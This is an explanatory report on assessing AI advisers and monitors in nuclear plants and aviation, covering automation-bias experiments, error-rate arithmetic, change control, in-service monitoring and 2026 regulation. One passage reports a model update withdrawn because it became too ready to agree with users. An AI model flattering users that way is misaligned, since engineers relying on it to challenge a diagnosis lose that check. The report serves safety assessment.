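| An assistant quotes an out-of-date procedure | A technician leaves a valve closed | The backup system cannot deliver water | A colleague's check of the valve |
| Diagnostic software mistakes a broken steam generator tube for a leak inside containment | The crew does not isolate the damaged steam generator | Radioactive coolant escapes through the steam system | The crew's own reading of the instruments |

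The pump and valve mistakes can go unnoticed for months. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, notes that risk analysts already model hidden faults left by maintenance, and that some wonder whether these will become more dominant. A crew facing an alarm, however, may have only minutes to respond. Kang, in *A Deliberate Cognitive Friction Framework for AI Overreliance Mitigation in Nuclear MCRs*, warns that operators who rely too much on AI could accept a wrong diagnosis, enter the wrong procedure and omit an essential safety action.

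Misleading information contributed to the core melting at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. An indicator light showed only that the valve had received a command to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. They also misread a high water level as a sign that the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted.

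### How often people catch wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for other evidence. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it.

Researchers first studied automation bias systematically in aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. When the automated aid did not report an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had no aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

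Professional pilots made similar errors. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes simulator studies in which pilots shut down an engine because of a false alert, although they had said beforehand that they would not. Adding a second person may not help much, because teams in another experiment did no better than individuals at noticing what the automation had missed.

Most of the recent controlled studies are from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong.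 Among the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports a larger experiment, with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each rated how likely ten patients were to need urgent care. Accurate AI predictions improved performance by 50 to 60 per cent. The most inaccurate predictions reduced it by more than 100 per cent, which probably means participants worried more about stable patients than about those in danger. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* attributes the decline to the nurses' inability to reliably tell when the AI was wrong, rather than to a lack of effort.

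The effect can be much smaller. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Correct feedback then raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points (9.6 among students). If the AI were right nine times in ten, its feedback would raise accuracy by about 11.6 points on average. AI advice can raise average accuracy and still cause errors that people would not have made alone. A safety assessor has to find out whether those errors occur in the cases where mistakes have the worst consequences.

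### Whether explanations and warnings help

There is little experimental evidence that an AI's explanations help people spot its mistakes, although in principle they should. Stein cites a randomised study of clinicians in 13 US states, in which accurate AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points and systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3. When the biased AI came with explanations, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. In the Ohio State experiment, the explanations highlighted patient data that did not support the wrong prediction, but participants mostly followed the prediction anyway.

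Warnings also have a limited effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which an aid for sorting images of cells by colour gave wrong advice on one type of image. People working alone misclassified 4 per cent of those images. People using the aid misclassified 35 per cent, or 32 per cent if they had been told about possible errors. The information helped more in a later phase, when the informed group misclassified 15 per cent of such images and the uninformed group 24 per cent.

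Nuclear regulators reached a similar view through discussion. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* summarises an exercise built around a mock case for real-time plant monitoring. Regulators or technical bodies from seven countries supported the exercise. Participants found that explainability is essential for justifying safety but is not enough by itself when an application could seriously affect safety. They also wanted justifications that an auditor could check and quantify, and several independent layers of protection. One option, according to Nuclear News, is to compare the AI's output with fixed rules or a physics model.

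The exercise tested no software, so the finding is expert judgement, but the experiments above make it more convincing. An explanation protects the plant only if a person reads it and notices the flaw, whereas a physics model can trigger an alarm when its output differs from the AI's.

### Control-room experiments and lost skills

Nuclear researchers have mostly tested whether advisory software helps operators when it works correctly. An early experiment at the Halden laboratory in Norway, *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System*, found that an expert system improved operators' diagnoses and led them to follow a more direct strategy. This strategy saves time when the software is right, but operators who search less widely may miss another cause. *Experimental Investigation into the Effects of Decision Support Systems on Operator Performance* (Lee and Seong, 2009) found that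 support systems reduced errors and workload, most clearly in complex situations with a lot of information to handle.

Kang and Lee (2024), in *Insights from Human Performance Experiments Integrating Operator Support Systems in Emergency Situations*, tested an aid that selects the necessary emergency steps and uses a neural network to diagnose the accident. Seventeen nuclear engineering students worked through emergencies on a simulator, nine with paper procedures and eight with the aid.

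| | Paper procedures | AI aid |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for the initial response | 15 min 21 s | 2 min 47 s |
| Task error rate | 2.48% | 0.56% |
| Wrong diagnoses | 2 of 9 | 0 of 8 |

The gain in speed is large and could matter in an emergency. The difference in diagnoses is much weaker evidence that the aid helps, because both mistakes would fall in the paper group about one time in four even if the aid made no difference. Kang and Lee report no trials in which the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, so their results cannot show whether the students would have caught one. Participants worried that the aid might reduce their overall awareness of the plant.

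Halden has been preparing experiments closer to this question. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes plans to test individual operators on a simulated small reactor while its automation hides a fault or works outside its limits.

People can also lose the skill they need to check the AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Other changes at the clinics could explain part of the drop. At a nuclear plant, such a loss of skill might go unnoticed for years, because accidents that operators must diagnose unaided are rare.

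### Multiplying the error rate by the miss rate

The chance that someone acts on a wrong answer is

P(wrong answer acted on) = P(AI is wrong) × P(person misses it, given that the AI is wrong)

Bye contrasts AI that answers correctly 94 per cent of the time with nuclear process control, which needs failure rates of around one in a million. If both figures are chances per answer, a person checking the AI could miss only about one in every 60,000 wrong answers to meet the nuclear rate. In none of the experiments described above did people catch errors nearly that reliably.

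Passing a licensing exam is useful evidence of a model's knowledge, but it doesn't solve the problem. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) applies the 80 per cent pass mark for human candidates to models. A model that only just passes gets one question in five wrong. Human candidates must also pass an operating test, and they work in a crew with procedures.

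The second factor is also hard to measure, because the AI and the person tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose a plant's engineers ask an assistant 10,000 questions a year, and the assistant is wrong on 1 per cent of them. The engineers know the routine subjects well and the unusual ones badly, and so does the assistant:

| Questions | Number | AI wrong | Wrong answers | Engineers miss | Wrong answers acted on |
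|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 5% | 0.45 |
| Unusual | 1,000 | 9.1% | 91 | 50% | 45.5 |

A tester who planted errors evenly across all the questions would find that engineers missed 9.5 per cent of them. Combining this with the AI's 1 per cent error rate gives an estimate of 9.5 wrong answers acted on each year. The true figure is about 46, because most of the AI's real errors are on subjects where the engineers are least able to spot them.

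The engineers' miss rate can also rise as the AI improves, because its errors become rarer. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in images resembling baggage scans. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. If a better model cut the AI's error rate tenfold and the engineers' miss rate tripled as a result, the number of wrong answers acted on would fall by a factor of only about three.

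### When advice needs a safety review

Bye draws the main boundary at the control loop, which consists of the functions that directly influence the plant's state in real time, including the operators' actions. Advice to a control-room crew falls inside this boundary, while an engineer's search through old event reports falls outside it unless someone turns the results into live advice for operators. A product can cross this boundary as it develops. Halldale Group reports that Nuclearn, whose software now handles paperwork, plans to add AI-assisted decision support for operators.

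This boundary is easy to apply, but it would put the summary of the backup pump's history outside the control loop, even though an omission could disable the pump. Bye recognises this link between maintenance and hidden failures. A stricter rule would cover the summary by requiring a safety review of advice if relying on what the AI says or omits could disable or delay a safety function, and no check independent of the AI would reveal the mistake in time.

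Under this rule, a procedure assistant could remain ordinary office software if a second technician always checks the valves against the official procedure. If that technician uses the same assistant, the check is no longer independent and the assistant needs a safety review. An assistant that gives diagnostic advice during an alarm would normally need a review too, because the crew has little time to verify the advice. US regulations reserve the label "safety-related" for equipment with defined roles in an accident, so an owner may have to apply the stricter rule even to an assistant without that label.

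### Testing the person and the software together

NRC staff use the guide NUREG-0711 to review human-factors engineering, the design of equipment and work around what people can reliably do. *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026) describes the main steps and explains that NRC staff can now adjust the depth of an advanced reactor review based on the design's novelty and importance for safety.

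For the diagnostic aid, the applicant would first decide whether the crew or the software makes the diagnosis. The applicant would then use task analysis to list what operators need to see to confirm the diagnosis, such as radiation readings from each steam generator. Reviewers would use a companion guide, NUREG-0700, to check that the display shows those readings clearly. Finally, crews would handle normal and abnormal events in a realistic simulator to show that people and equipment work together.

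A document assistant must cite its sources so that an engineer can open each passage and check its wording, date and revision. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, see retrieved sources as a way to cross-check a language model, but warn that too many can hide an important message. Citations help engineers avoid acting on incorrect statements (errors of commission), but they cannot reveal what a summary left out, such as an overdue seal replacement, so someone still has to search the maintenance records independently from time to time.

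The simulator trials should include deliberate errors in the AI's advice. These should resemble the software's real mistakes, including omissions, and come after enough correct advice that people have begun to trust it. They should also be rare, because people who expect an error in every session will check the advice more carefully than they would at work. A comparison group without the AI shows which mistakes the advice caused. If 59 independent trials each contain one error and people catch them all, the tester can claim a miss rate below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Many experiments are smaller. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study of a simulated chemical control room, had 23 people in each group. If 23 people each met one planted error and all caught it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 12 per cent at the same confidence level.

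Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", randomly mixing good and bad advice during real work to keep operators alert. This would be dangerous in an emergency, when a crew has no time to work out which advice is good, so planted errors belong in simulators and training.

If people miss too many errors, the owner can change the timing of the advice. Stein recommends structured independent verification and regular exercises without AI, and Kang proposes delaying the AI's conclusion so that operators think for themselves first. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much less among the radiography participants, who diagnosed first, than among the mammogram readers, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute this to the order alone. Delaying the advice also takes time, which a crew may not have during an alarm. In that situation, the owner could use a conventional calculation to check the AI, or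 limit the software to displaying plant data without a diagnosis.

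## Approving changes and monitoring the system in service

A certificate covers one configuration. Failure-free tests are evidence only for the version of the program that passed them, and a simulator trial of an AI adviser shows only how well people catch that model's errors. Plants and airliners stay in service for decades, and their owners keep changing them. Regulators therefore need rules for which changes require new approval, and ways to detect when an earlier claim is no longer true.

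### Screening changes at a US nuclear plant

A US licensee may change much of its plant without asking the NRC first. The rule is 10 CFR 50.59, which eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* gives in full. It refers to the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the equipment and the analyses behind the licence. The licensee needs a licence amendment if a change alters the technical specifications, the operating limits that form part of the licence, or if it would do any of the following:

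- increase the frequency or consequences of an accident more than minimally
- increase the likelihood or consequences of an equipment malfunction more than minimally
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
- depart from an analysis method that the safety report relies on

Suppose a plant replaces the relay controllers on two redundant pumps with digital ones that run the same program. Each new controller may be more reliable than the old one, but a single software fault could now stop both pumps. If the safety report considered only the loss of one pump, losing both is a malfunction with a new result. An office software assistant that searches documents normally affects no function in the safety report, so a plant can install or replace it without this evaluation.

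If a change needs no license amendment, the licensee records why and sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months, so the NRC may learn of a change long after the licensee has made it.

The San Onofre plant in California shows the risk. Between 2009 and 2011, its owner installed four redesigned steam generators in two reactors, after concluding that most of the redesign did not need a license amendment. A tube leaked on 31 January 2012, after less than a year of use. The tubes had been vibrating against each other, and the manufacturer's computer model had greatly underestimated the speed of the steam around them. Neither reactor restarted. In 2014, the NRC's inspector general found that the agency had missed an opportunity to question the owner's screening.

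In July 2026 the NRC proposed two changes to the rule. Under the proposal, a licensee could use calculated risk figures to show that an increase is minimal, if its risk model fully covers the change and the plant keeps its safety margins and layers of protection. The analyst would probably have to assume that a learned component always fails, as with common-cause software faults.

A licensee could also change an analysis method without prior review if the NRC had already approved its programme for checking that kind of method. The agency would then review how the licensee checks its models instead of reviewing each model. The NRC argues, fairly, that the present rule discourages plants from adopting more accurate methods. But San Onofre is a reason to examine such programmes closely, because its trouble began with a model that people trusted too much. Comments closed on 31 August, according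 to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). A forum post by Marlin (2026), *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A*, gave December as the expected date of the final rule.

### Design changes and airworthiness directives

The FAA treats a change to an aircraft's design as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that matters to airworthiness. All other changes are major. A manufacturer usually seeks approval for a major change by applying to amend its type certificate, while another company that wants to make such a change needs a supplemental type certificate.

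When software changes, DO-178C requires a change impact analysis, in which the developer traces the changed code to the requirements and tests it could affect, then repeats the affected work. If a programmer changes the oil-pressure limit in the turbine shutdown program, the fire-handle logic may need little more than a repeat of its existing tests. Retraining a neural network can alter every weight, so no comparable analysis can show that the effects are confined to one function, and the developer has to test the whole network again.

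An airworthiness directive is a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. Nobody may operate an aircraft that does not comply. In 2015 the FAA issued one for the Boeing 787 after Boeing found a software fault in a laboratory test. The units controlling the generators would shut down after 248 days of continuous power. That figure matches a counter that adds one every hundredth of a second and runs out of room at 2³¹:

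2³¹ / (100 × 86,400) ≈ 248.6 days

If an airline had switched on all the main units at the same time, they could all shut down at the same time, even in flight. The FAA ordered airlines to turn the power off regularly until a software fix was ready. Directives like this one and the 2025 A320 directive depend on records of which aircraft carry which version.

### Periodic tests and event reports

Periodic tests find hardware that has failed without anyone noticing, and event reports let other owners learn from a failure. A US nuclear plant must normally notify the NRC within four hours of an unplanned reactor trip, and must send a written report on many kinds of event within 60 days. NRC's *Event Notification Reports for 2025* (2025) shows that the agency posts notifications nearly every working day. In September 2026 the NRC proposed to change the reporting of nonemergency events and defects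 and to reduce routine reporting, according to gHale.

These reporting rules mostly concern effects on the plant. If an AI assistant gives the wrong valve position and a second technician notices, there is usually nothing to report. Suppliers of safety-related parts must report serious defects, but this duty does not normally cover office software. A fault in an assistant used at dozens of plants could therefore produce many harmless errors without any regulator seeing the pattern.

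### Frozen, retrained and replaced models

An AI model can change in several ways, and sometimes its surroundings change instead.

| | What evidence lapses | What the owner must repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | None while conditions stay the same; claims about its inputs lapse if sensors, fuel, procedures or equipment change | Check that the files are unchanged; test again after a relevant plant change |
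| Model retrained by the licensee | Failure-free record, accuracy, robustness and people's rate of missing its errors | Data checks, tests on fresh data, tests on the installed computer, and trials with users if its errors have changed |
| Cloud model replaced by the vendor without notice | The same evidence, on a date the owner does not know | The same tests, but the owner may lack the training data and have no way back to the old version |

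In all three cases, the evidence for a conventional trip or one-way link remains valid if the new model has no additional way to affect the plant, though the trip would have to act more often if the new model were worse.

According to *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), the FAA's road map separates "learned" AI, which developers train before deployment, from "learning" AI, which adapts in service and needs extra oversight. A cloud model is "learned" AI between updates, but for an owner who gets no notice of those updates, it behaves more like "learning" AI.

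Updates can have large side effects. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84 to 51 per cent. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to another model within days because it had become too ready to agree with users, although the update had looked good in the company's routine evaluations. A plant that used such a model to challenge an engineer's diagnosis could have lost much of that protection as soon as the update took effect.

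An owner can reduce this risk by contracting for a fixed version, advance notice of its retirement and enough overlap to test the replacement. Asking the model a set of questions with known answers each day may reveal a change that the vendor did not announce, but it cannot prove that there has been none. A model that the vendor may replace at any time is therefore a poor basis for a safety claim.

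### How monthly updates undo a failure-free record

Suppose a group of plants uses a cloud model to flag maintenance reports that describe damage to safety equipment. The model receives 500 such reports a month. Engineers also read every report, so they would notice if the model missed one. After three years, the model has flagged all 18,000.

If the model had stayed the same, the formula for failure-free tests would put its miss rate below 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ with 95 per cent confidence. But the vendor replaced it every month. The current version has handled at most 500 of the reports, which supports an upper bound of only 6 × 10⁻³, 36 times weaker. On the first day after an update, the new version has no service record.

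The owner might object that the versions have a lot in common, so 36 good months must count for something. They do count as evidence about the vendor's updates. By the same reasoning as for a supplier's earlier products, the chance that the next 12 versions are all good is

37/49 ≈ 76 per cent

This leaves about a one-in-four chance of a bad version within a year. That estimate is optimistic, because a version that misses one report in 1,000 has about a 61 per cent chance of getting through a month of 500 reports without a miss.

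To claim a miss rate below 10⁻³, the owner needs about 3,000 reports without a miss, which takes six months of service. If the model changes monthly, no version stays in service long enough to support that claim. The owner could update it less often, or keep 3,000 old reports with known answers and run every new version on them first. However, a version with a miss rate of exactly 10⁻³ would pass such a test about 5 per cent of the time. If all 12 versions in a year were that poor, the chance that at least one would pass is 46 per cent. The owner should therefore use a longer test and keep adding new reports, especially if the vendor might train on the old ones.

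### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has the most developed procedure for approving AI updates in advance. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for this in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

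The plan has three parts: a description of the modifications, a protocol for making them and an assessment of their impact. The table shows what each part might contain in a nuclear plant's plan for software that monitors a pump.

| FDA requirement | Possible entry for the pump monitor |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain once a year on new vibration data from the same type of pump; no new outputs or uses |
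| Protocol: data | Where the data come from, who labels faults, and which pumps the team keeps aside for testing |
| Protocol: retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining |
| Protocol: evaluation | Minimum detection rate and maximum false-alarm rate, with the number of test cases |
| Protocol: update | How staff install the version, tell users and return to the old one |
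| Impact assessment | What could get worse, how the tests would reveal it, and how several changes might interact |

The device must keep its intended use, and the FDA expects the plan to list a limited number of specific changes. A version that fails the agreed tests stays out of service. A change outside the plan goes through the ordinary screening, which may require a new submission.

An early example was Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff position an ultrasound probe to take pictures of the heart. The FDA authorised it with such a plan in February 2020, before the agency had formal guidance on such plans. Most authorised AI devices still don't have one.

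One criticism is that a series of individually acceptable updates can gradually make a device worse. Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon showed this in a 2021 statistical study and called it "bio-creep". If each monthly version may be half a percentage point less accurate than the last, a device's accuracy could fall from 95 to 89 per cent in a year while passing every test. Comparing each version with the original as well as the previous one limits the loss, although chance errors still build up over many tests.

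Other critics point out that manufacturers run the tests themselves, and that public summaries often give outsiders too little detail to judge the plan. Some make the opposite complaint, that listing changes in advance is too restrictive for a fast-moving technology. A plan suits annual retraining on similar data much better than a switch to a new general-purpose model, whose errors nobody can describe beforehand. Requiring the list seems right for safety equipment, since the regulator has no other basis for approving a version it has not seen.

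The NRC's proposal on analysis methods would similarly approve a process instead of each result. It cites separate FDA guidance on the credibility of computer models. The proposal covers calculations in the safety report, so it would not by itself authorise updates to AI software running in a plant. A nuclear version of the plan would also have less data to draw on, because a particular fault may occur at a plant once in ten years, while a hospital can test an update on thousands of new patients.

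### What to watch after approval

*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* finds that practical guidance for AI in service is still vague or leaves the work to developers and operators. Four kinds of records would cover most of what an assessor needs.

Data drift means that a model's inputs no longer resemble those it was trained on, for example because a new sensor reads two degrees higher. Concept drift means that the same input now requires a different answer, for example because a new bearing vibrates strongly even when healthy. Monitoring the inputs can reveal data drift, but staff can detect concept drift only by comparing the model's answers with what they find in the machine. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert after Covid-19 changed its mix of patients and caused spurious alarms, even though nobody had changed the model.

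Limits for drift alarms need to be set carefully. If a program checks 53 independent inputs every day, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, staff will get at least one false alarm on 41 per cent of days. Faulty instruments will also cause some alarms. According to the NRC, a Curtiss-Wright engineer reported at its May 2026 meeting on condition monitoring that bad or unreliable instruments caused most of the alarms from the company's software.

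**Calibration.** When a diagnostic model reports 90 per cent confidence, it should be right about 90 per cent of the time. Out of 200 such diagnoses, 180 should be correct, give or take about four. If only 165 are, the reported confidence is too high. With 20 diagnoses a year, a drop in accuracy from 90 to 82.5 per cent could go unnoticed for several years.

When staff override the AI's advice more often, the model may have got worse. A drop in overrides is harder to interpret, because staff may have stopped checking the advice. The log should therefore record whether the person or the AI turned out to be right. Planting an occasional error during staff training also shows whether people are still checking.

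**Near misses** include wrong advice that a colleague caught and dangerous commands that an independent trip blocked. Owners need to record them even where no regulation requires it, and share them with the vendor and other plants. They should also record the number of uses, since ten near misses in 1,000 answers are much worse than ten in a million.

For each record, the owner has to decide in advance at what level to investigate and at what level to take the AI out of service. Otherwise staff will have to set these limits while under pressure to keep the system running.

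### When AI replaces an equipment test

In the pump example, the AI advised postponing a test that provides evidence for the pump itself. Some companies now want to make this use of AI official. The US rule 10 CFR 50.55a incorporates a testing code from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which requires plants to test most safety pumps every three months. Each test lasts at least two minutes, under conditions as stable as the system allows. Because this specific rule governs the tests, a licensee that wants a different method generally needs the NRC to authorise an alternative.

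TerraPower plans to use continuous monitoring to meet ASME's newer testing standard, OM-2, at its Natrium reactor in Wyoming. The company said at the May meeting that it could monitor every valve in the plant continuously and hopes eventually to monitor nine units from one remote centre. The NRC is preparing guidance on the standard.

Godbole, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the idea in research for the NRC, reported in *Technical Considerations in the Application of Advanced Condition Monitoring for Inservice Testing Program*. They trained neural networks to estimate a leak inside a reactor coolant pump, where hot coolant escapes into a heat exchanger. The data came from nine runs of a plant simulator, covering three stages of fuel life and three power levels. The team reduced 92 recorded variables to 53 and set aside 30 per cent of the data for the final test.

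For leaks of up to 5 gallons a minute, the networks' typical error was 0.02 to 0.03 gallons a minute. The team compared this with an operating limit of 10 gallons a minute; the simulator's alarms responded only above 50. Simple linear regression had errors of about 0.09 to 0.11, also well below the limit, so a plant might prefer it because it is easier to check. The networks' errors grew when the leak rate changed quickly.

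These results are weak evidence that the networks would work on a real pump. The test data came from the same nine runs as the training data, and every run followed the same schedule, with the leak increasing every ten minutes. A network could score well partly by recognising how far the run had progressed. Godbole and colleagues noticed that one network seemed to predict increases in the leak and suggested that it had detected early signs of them, but it may have learnt the schedule instead. The listed variables also include the simulator's internal flag for this leak, which a real plant would not have. If the network received that flag as an input, the accuracy figures would mean very little. A better test would use leaks that start at random times, at a plant or test rig not used in training.

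Reactor coolant pumps also run continuously, so there is plenty to measure. An auxiliary feedwater pump stands idle, so vibration data cannot show whether it will start. The quarterly test checks this by running the pump.

Testing that pump every two years instead of every three months would raise its PFD about eightfold. If the plant relies on AI to offset this increase, the AI must promptly detect at least seven in eight failures. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence requires the AI to detect 23 failures without missing any. At two hidden failures per million hours, it would take about 1,300 pump-years for that many to occur. A test rig with deliberately damaged pumps could provide the failures sooner, if the damage resembles the damage that occurs in service.

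An update to the monitoring model would then affect the safety evidence for the hardware as well as for the model. If the plant has not shown that the new version detects seven failures in eight, it can no longer claim the pump's PFD, even though the pump is unchanged. The safest way to introduce such a monitor is to run it alongside the quarterly tests for several years and compare the results. After each update, the plant should return to quarterly tests until the new version has passed the same trials.

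## Deciding whether comparable standards should be required of AI

Plant owners who freeze an AI model, test each new version and log its near misses mostly do so by choice. US law requires such evidence only where the software affects equipment or analyses that a regulator already controls. Lawmakers, engineers and AI companies disagree about whether to require more, both for AI inside safety functions and for general-purpose models, which some people want governments to license before anyone has chosen a use for them.

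### The law in late 2026

The widest-ranging law, the EU's AI Act of 2024, treats AI as high-risk if the supplier intends it as a safety component in managing road traffic, operating critical digital infrastructure, or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. In the 2024 text, a safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Nuclear power is not listed, but nuclear plants supply electricity, so a neural network that could trip a reactor would probably be high-risk. An assistant that only searches documents would probably be exempt, because the Act exempts AI that performs a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk.

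The EU AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, keep technical records, let people oversee it and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but it sets no maximum failure rate. For critical infrastructure, the supplier assesses its own compliance, with no outside body involved. On its own, the Act therefore requires much less than a nuclear or aviation regulator, which can refuse approval.

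These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which was in force by late July according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for AI in critical infrastructure (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *AI Act*) and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under EU product-safety law, such as lifts (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to have technical standards ready before companies must comply. The Act generally exempts systems already on the market on the relevant date until their design changes significantly.

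Most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, the European Commission must take those duties into account when it writes aviation rules, and EASA's 2025 proposal is part of that work. An aircraft manufacturer therefore has no deadline like the power company's and depends on EASA's rules or special conditions.

The United States has no general law on AI in critical infrastructure, and sector regulators apply their existing rules. The NRC would hold a neural network that trips a reactor to the same redundancy and separation requirements as a set of relays. CISA's advice on AI in control systems is voluntary.

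Congress has discussed changing this. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft from June that would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, in a draft that would also override state laws. Legislation had largely stalled by 30 November, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), though Democrats will control both houses from January.

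California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. The laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). They apply to the companies that develop the models and do not specify what a power company must prove before using one.

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which became law in April 2025, addresses the subject more directly. *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025) requires an owner who lets a critical AI system control all or part of a critical facility to write a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must consider recognised guidance, such as the AI framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but the owner writes it after deploying the system, whereas certification requires evidence before deployment.

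An earlier, stricter draft from the Montana Legislature would have required owners to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to test a fallback plan. Legislators later removed the shutdown requirement, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. That requirement was the most useful part of the bill, because an owner can test a fallback without knowing how often the AI fails. The legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so the next chance to restore it is in 2027. Because federal law reserves nuclear safety and most aviation safety for federal agencies, a state law like this one matters mainly for dams, grids and waterworks.

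### Four positions on AI in safety functions

The neural network that looks for small coolant leaks, which needs a PFD of 10⁻³, is a test case for the main positions. Suppose that it can request a reactor trip but not prevent one, and that simulations have shown only that it catches at least nine leaks in ten. If the plant has one leak a century, and one in 100 undetected leaks damages the fuel, then without the network a leak would damage the fuel once in 10,000 years on average.

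#### Require the same standard

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argued in a 2025 paper that safety-critical and defence systems must respect established risk thresholds, and that large AI models should not be exempt. Khlaaf is head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She and West accuse AI companies of replacing proven safety methods with vaguer ones. US nuclear rules already have much the same effect as requiring AI to meet established thresholds.

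Holding AI to a comparable standard is sound if "standard" means the safety target, because people living near a plant suffer the same harm whether a relay or a neural network fails to act. If the standard also required the same evidence, no neural network could pass. Engineers have never required identical evidence for relays and conventional software, even though they hold both to the target set for the function.

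The leak detector does not meet the target, so the plant could not claim credit for it. That is the right result if the owner needs the detector to justify the licence. But missing the target should not keep the detector out of a plant that has no other way to find small leaks.

#### Certify the whole system and leave the AI unrated

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC come closest to this position when they suggest trusting the overall design instead of the AI. They offer this as one approach, not a general rule. An assessor would ask only whether the plant as a whole is safer with the network than without it.

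Catching nine leaks in ten prevents 9 × 10⁻⁵ accidents a year. Each false trip adds a risk of its own, if the cooling again fails after one shutdown in 10,000. If the network causes f false trips a year, the plant gains as long as

f × 10⁻⁴ < 9 × 10⁻⁵

or f < 0.9. With one false trip in ten years, the network removes about 80 per cent of the original risk. With one a year, it makes the plant slightly more dangerous.

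This calculation needs the network's measured miss rate and false-trip rate. Calling the AI "unrated" therefore works only if it means that the AI has no SIL or DAL of its own, and the owner still measures both rates.

#### Write new standards for AI

EASA and the joint SAE–EUROCAE committee favour new standards, and the EU's lawmakers made the AI Act depend on them. The NRC working group also wanted new guidance, though it gave outside AI standards a low ranking. They argue that the old methods do not fit neural networks.

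New standards take time, and the EU's duties for critical infrastructure now start 16 months late partly because the standards are not ready. A committee also cannot standardize a method that does not exist yet, which is why the first aviation standard stops at DAL C. Khlaaf and West's criticism applies here as well, because a committee under pressure to approve AI could define success as something easier to show than safety. One protection is to keep the existing failure targets and let the new standard change only the evidence required to show they are met. The leak detector would have to wait until a standard covered functions as critical as its own.

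#### Bar AI from the most dangerous functions

The European Cockpit Association would prohibit safety-critical use of systems whose decisions nobody can follow. CISA and its partners reject language models for safety decisions in control systems. In 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*, Khlaaf calls the claims in an Energy Department presentation on AI in nuclear plants "quite concerning" and says they include eliminating human intervention. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) warns that, over the longer term, AI could introduce unexpected kinds of failure while operators, regulators and researchers lose the skills to deal with them.

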